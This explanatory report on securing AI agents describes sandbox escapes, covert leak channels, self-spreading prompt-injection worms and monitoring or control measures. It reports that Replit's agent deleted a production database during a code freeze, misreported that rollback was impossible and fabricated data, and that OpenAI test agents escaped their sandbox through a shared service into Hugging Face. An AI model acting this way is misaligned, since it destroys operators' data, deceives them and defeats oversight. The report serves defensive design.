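*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agents, which includes unexpected code execution. *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents* (Velida) quotes OWASP's recommendations for this risk, which include never running code with administrator rights, limiting network access, checking code between generation and execution, and requiring human approval for runs with extra privileges. Developers should also keep the list of automatically approved actions under version control so that they can review every change. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) recommends regular simulated attacks and warns against treating assurance as "one and done".

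NIST publishes a general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and is adapting it for AI through documents it calls overlays. It released a concept paper for the overlays in August 2025 (NIST, 2025), and its project page lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among the proposed uses. Vendors can already compare their products with the general catalogue. Davidovich and colleagues do so for their network and privilege restrictions, but state that they are not claiming compliance.

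### Evidence a buyer can demand

Isolation mechanisms can support a claim that a sandbox isolates code, but other claims need additional evidence, as *AI Sandboxes* (2026) points out. A buyer can match each of a vendor's claims with a request:

| Claim | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| The product checks the agent's actions | A list of the action paths it covers and misses under the buyer's own settings |
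| It blocks attacks | Every test and its result, the number of independent tests of each kind, and what the attackers knew |
| Its logs are accurate | A comparison with another tool's record, and proof that the agent cannot change either |
| It fails safely | A demonstration in which someone stops the policy service and then tries a forbidden action |
| It rarely disrupts work | False blocks per 10,000 legitimate actions on similar work, plus failed tasks and added costs |
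| It is up to date | The engine's version, the dates of recent fixes, and a software bill of materials, which lists the product's components |

The request about coverage matters because a rule can be present without having any effect. Shaw found that if an administrator lists permitted destinations but does not tell Oathpost's MCP gateway where each tool connects, the system marks the rule "not applicable" and allows the call. The log records this, but an administrator who reads only the policy would believe the restriction works.

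Some sandbox products lag months behind security fixes, so a vendor's test results may be for a different version from the one the buyer installs. The buyer should ask for the tests as well as the results, and run the tests on its own machines before first use and after each update.

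## Harm that an execution-time firewall does not stop

A firewall can pass every acceptance test and still let an agent do serious damage. The tests show only that the firewall enforces its rules, and some harm comes from actions the rules allow.

### Deleting data with a valid account

Suppose the company moves its sales figures from `q3.xlsx` to a database on another server and gives the agent an account to correct entries. The firewall on the laptop allows connections to that server. A script that corrects one entry makes the same system calls as a script that deletes them all. Both open a connection, send encrypted bytes and read the reply. The deletion happens on the database server, which logs it as a valid request from an authorised user.

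In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' network SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service. The agent deleted the live production database, which held the real data, during a code freeze, when nobody should change the program. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" them. Nothing outside the model enforced that instruction or the freeze.

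As Fortune (2025) reported, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing better recovery, a planning-only mode, and the automatic separation of production databases from development databases, which programmers use to try out changes. The separation would have prevented the deletion, and so would several other rules, but each of them also blocks some useful work:

| Rule for the production database | Effect on the deletion | Work it blocks |
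|---|---|---|
| No connection | Prevents it | Finding faults that appear only with real data |
| Read-only account | Prevents it | Correcting wrong entries |
| Account that can add and edit entries but not delete them | Prevents it, but the agent could still overwrite every entry | Removing duplicates, or erasing a customer's data on request |
| Approval by a person for each deletion | Prevents it if the person spots the mistake | Running overnight without supervision |

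An execution-time firewall can enforce the first rule by blocking the server's address. The database has to enforce the second and third. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator could write:

```
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON sales TO agent;
GRANT UPDATE (region) ON sales TO agent;
```

The first line lets the agent's account read and add entries, and the second lets it change an entry's region. The account cannot delete entries or change amounts, but it can still set every region to `North`. Narrower credentials therefore limit the damage but do not prevent all of it.

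The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a gym-booking agent that had permission to call the booking service but no limit on whose reservations it could change. CoSAI recommends limiting each permission to a specific person, action, resource and condition. For example, a sales manager's agent could change the region on entries from the manager's own team, provided no freeze is in force. If the agent hands the job to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should get no more access than the agent has. A credential proxy does not set these limits by itself.

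### Backups and approval

An agent whose account has narrow permissions can still ruin the data it is allowed to edit, though backups reduce the damage. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It says better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents get more access.

A deletion at a random moment destroys an average of 12 hours of changes if the company backs up nightly, or 30 minutes if it backs up hourly. The company also has to keep backups long enough for someone to notice an error. If nobody notices a wrong region for ten days and the company keeps backups for seven, every remaining copy contains the error. The agent's account should have no access to the backups.

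Operators should also practise restoring their data, because an agent's account of what it has destroyed is a poor guide to what they can recover. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but in a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that it had worked after all.

Recovery can also erase good work. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback covers database changes and affects the entire development environment. It is often better to restore the backup to a separate database and copy back only the missing entries.

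Restoring a backup cannot undo a sent email or a payment. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends explicit authorisation for actions that are destructive or affect outside systems, and very little friction for routine, reversible ones. The agent must not be able to skip the approval. One way to ensure this is to withhold permission for such actions from the agent's account and give it to a small separate service that acts only after a person approves.

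The approval request should show the effect as well as the command. In PostgreSQL, the service can run a deletion inside a transaction, count the affected entries and show the prompt "Delete 4,812 of 4,812 entries?" If the person refuses, the service cancels the transaction and the entries remain. Other users may have to wait for the person's answer before they can change those entries, so the request needs a time limit. In some databases, including MySQL, deleting a whole table is permanent immediately, so the service has to get approval before it runs the command.

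### Wrong results

A script can break none of the firewall's rules and still produce a wrong figure. Suppose `q3.xlsx` lists sales of 120,000, 90,000, 60,000 and 30,000 euros for four regions, followed by a row with their total. A script that adds up the whole column reports 600,000 euros instead of 300,000.

An agent can also invent results. According to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), Lemkin's agent fabricated data that hid its error. The entry is partly AI-generated, and it describes the data loss as permanent, which Lemkin's account contradicts.

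In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) saw no general technical way, short of certification, to ensure that a program does what its maker promised. He noted that a dissatisfied customer at least has the incorrect output as evidence, but the output is useful as evidence only if someone has a correct figure to compare it with. The policy keeps `q3.xlsx` read-only, so anyone can repeat the calculation from the original. A second script from the same model might repeat the mistake, so a total from the accounting system is a better check.

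### The confinement problem

A leak leaves no such evidence. Lampson's confinement problem is how to let an untrusted program use someone's data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. Access rules alone cannot solve this, because the program has to read the data to do its job. Suppose `q3.xlsx` also contains the discounts of 200 customers. The script is allowed to read them, and an accomplice, such as another program on the laptop, is designed to obtain them.

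Lampson distinguished three kinds of channel:

| Channel | Lampson's example | Equivalent on the laptop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | A temporary file that the accomplice reads before it disappears | A file in a shared temporary folder | A private folder for each job |
| Legitimate | Information encoded in the bill for the service | Discounts hidden in the wording of the summary | A fixed format and a check of the figures |
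| Covert | Changes in how heavily the program uses the computer | A second program that measures how busy the processor is | A limit on the rate, or a separate machine |

Storage can be hard to recognise. Some systems do not let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. A confined program with permission only to read the file can then signal a 1 by holding it open and a 0 by closing it, and an accomplice can read the signal by testing whether writing is possible. Lampson proposes giving the confined program its own copy of the file when someone else wants to write to the original, so the accomplice cannot tell whether the confined program has the file open.

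A legitimate channel has to stay open, but its user can limit how much information it carries. If the summary consists of four totals, each a whole number below one million, it can carry at most 4 × log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 80 bits. A discount with 16 possible levels takes four bits, so the summary could leak about 20 customers' discounts. If the harness also calculates the totals and rejects any difference, the program cannot hide a message in them. Lampson called this masking, meaning that the caller determines everything the program puts into the channel. Nobody can determine every word of a written summary in advance, so a leak through free text can be reduced but not eliminated.

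Covert channels are the hardest to close. Lampson pointed out that a program can send information reliably through any effect on the system's performance, however small, by encoding the information to survive the noise, though the rate may be very low. At an assumed one bit per second, the script would need 800 seconds to send all 200 discounts. The policy's 60-second limit would reduce the leak to 15 discounts per run. At the same rate, sending a model's 140 gigabytes of weights would take about 35,000 years. A low rate, like the cap on a model server's traffic, therefore protects weights but not short secrets.

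Steven Lipner, responding to Lampson in 1975, argued that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of performance. Closing covert channels seemed to him to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", according to a passage quoted in Portland State University's teaching slides (2007). Purdue University's slides describe the idea of giving each program a virtual clock that would advance only with that program's activity. It is unclear whether this could work, since users also have clocks outside the system.

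*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that such a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so a software update will rarely remove it. Schneider showed that a monitor cannot enforce information-flow rules exactly, so an execution-time firewall cannot recognise every leak either. Running the job on a separate machine removes the shared processor, memory and disk, but the time when the result arrives can still carry a little information. For most companies, covert channels are a smaller worry than ordinary network connections, which carry far more data and need no cooperating program on the same machine.

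### Shared services

Lampson also stated a rule that matters more in practice: any program that a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. Many sandboxes break this rule because agents need outside services, such as a server that supplies software packages. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests left their sandbox through a service that the sandbox shared with other systems, then broke into parts of Hugging Face.

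OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. Its main remedies combine confined execution with independent layers of defence:

- **Virtual machines.** High-risk or untrusted model code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- **Two layers of network isolation.** One set of controls applies at the sandbox and another at the cluster, the group of machines that runs the sandboxes. Further controls prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries.
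- **Safer supporting services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet indirectly through another system. If a job needs web pages, it can use only a controlled cache.
- **Continuous testing.** OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack these boundaries regularly, because a series of harmless-looking changes can open a gap.
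- **Faster detection and shutdown.** OpenAI is adding sensors on the host machines, decoys that raise an alarm, and a way to halt every test of a particular type.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the aim is that a single compromise should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

Layered defenses work only if the layers fail independently. If two network controls each fail against 1% of attacks, and their failures are independent, both fail against 1% × 1% = 0.01% of attacks. But if the same administrator account manages both controls, and 0.5% of attacks capture that account, both fail against about 0.51% of attacks, roughly 50 times as many. Adding a third control under the same account would hardly lower this figure, while moving one of the two controls to a separate account would lower it much more.

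OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in that hour, so OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown.

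OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, about an incident it had studied closely, so it is weak evidence of how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar one. An alert also prevents harm only if someone acts on it. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

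A smaller company can apply the same ideas more cheaply. The Cloud Security Alliance blames a single piece of shared infrastructure with broader access than it needed, and advises strict egress limits and short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials. For the spreadsheet job, an administrator can install the Python library in the sandbox beforehand, so the script does not need a package server. If other jobs need one, each can have its own read-only copy of the packages.

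### Ordinary failure or new danger?

Engineers disagree about what the incident shows about sandboxes. The security engineer Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that it was a classic isolation failure, because every agent could reach a shared component that also had network access. Horatau compares this with web browsers, whose designers assume that attackers will eventually break the sandbox, so they add more barriers and monitoring. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks that even an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped from such a sandbox with suitable tools. He thinks people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

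Anthropic's experience gives this side some support. According to Willison, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude reached real organisations' systems. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open, so Claude did not need to escape. Trying to reach an outside server before each run would have exposed the mistake.

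Others argue that strong models need air-gapped test environments, meaning dedicated machines with no physical connection to the internet or to other systems. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting company Accenture, as saying that air-gapping "isn't optional anymore". *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relays a warning that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills.

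Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the incident, but they do not regard the control of agents as a solved problem. They call for more research, tools that make known methods easy to use, and changes in how companies are run. They expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment (training models to pursue the goals their developers intend). They write that many AI safety researchers see the incident mainly as a failure of alignment and expect the problem to grow as agents learn to conceal their reasoning.

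The engineers' account of what caused this incident is more convincing. OpenAI is now adopting separate networks, narrow access and isolated services, which are all old remedies. But OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, so knowing the right principles did not ensure that anyone found the gap. A more capable model may be able to exploit a smaller gap.

An air gap is therefore a reasonable requirement for tests of a model's hacking ability. The testers can copy in everything the test needs, and the developer has the weights, so it can run the model on disconnected machines. An air gap is a poor fit for everyday work. An agent that uses a model in a provider's data centre stops working without a connection, and a disconnected machine gets security fixes only when someone carries them in. People also have to carry the results out, so they should treat any code in them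 as untrusted.

A forum user, deepy, suggests an intermediate option of running gVisor inside a virtual machine and removing every service with internet access. An attacker would then have to get through both gVisor and the virtual machine instead of finding one bug in a proxy. Agents might still pass messages through a shared offline service, though read-only services should make this much easier to prevent. deepy also raises the objection that relying on better security might lead OpenAI to resume training stronger models before anyone has solved the alignment problem.

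### When agents pass instructions to each other

A sandbox around each agent does not control what the agents tell each other. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, considers this danger. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. In a passage that Willison quotes, his argument about worms, programs that spread by copying themselves, runs as follows:

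1. A message can hijack an agent that reads it.
2. The hijacked agent can pass the message to another agent.
3. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but left each other instructions in a shared store, and these changed what the recipients did.
4. Personal agents share email, chat and documents, so they have everything a worm needs.

Green also cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves, although he knows of none spreading outside tests.

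Horatau's criticism of the shared component suggests removing the channel or making it read-only. That works for a package store, which agents only need to read from, but not for email, because a personal agent that cannot send messages is much less useful. On the scale of the danger, Kapoor and Narayanan, writing two weeks before Green, observed that rogue agents had attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. OpenAI also found that some of its agents refused to follow such messages, and it is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

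A worm keeps spreading only if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average. If each agent writes to 20 others, the worm dies out when fewer than 5% of them follow the message, since 20 × 0.05 = 1. At 10%, each hijacked agent hijacks two more, and the fifth round adds 32. If a rule limits each agent to five recipients, the worm dies out at any rate below 20%. These figures assume that every recipient is another agent with similar access and that no agent receives the message twice.

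A gateway can enforce the limit on recipients, but requiring approval for unfamiliar addresses would help little, because a worm can spread through people the user already writes to. Under a stricter rule, an agent that has read an outside message could draft a reply, but a person would have to send it. This interrupts the worm's spread if the person reads the draft. However, someone would have to approve almost every reply to outside email, and answering those emails is much of the work that people want a personal agent to do.
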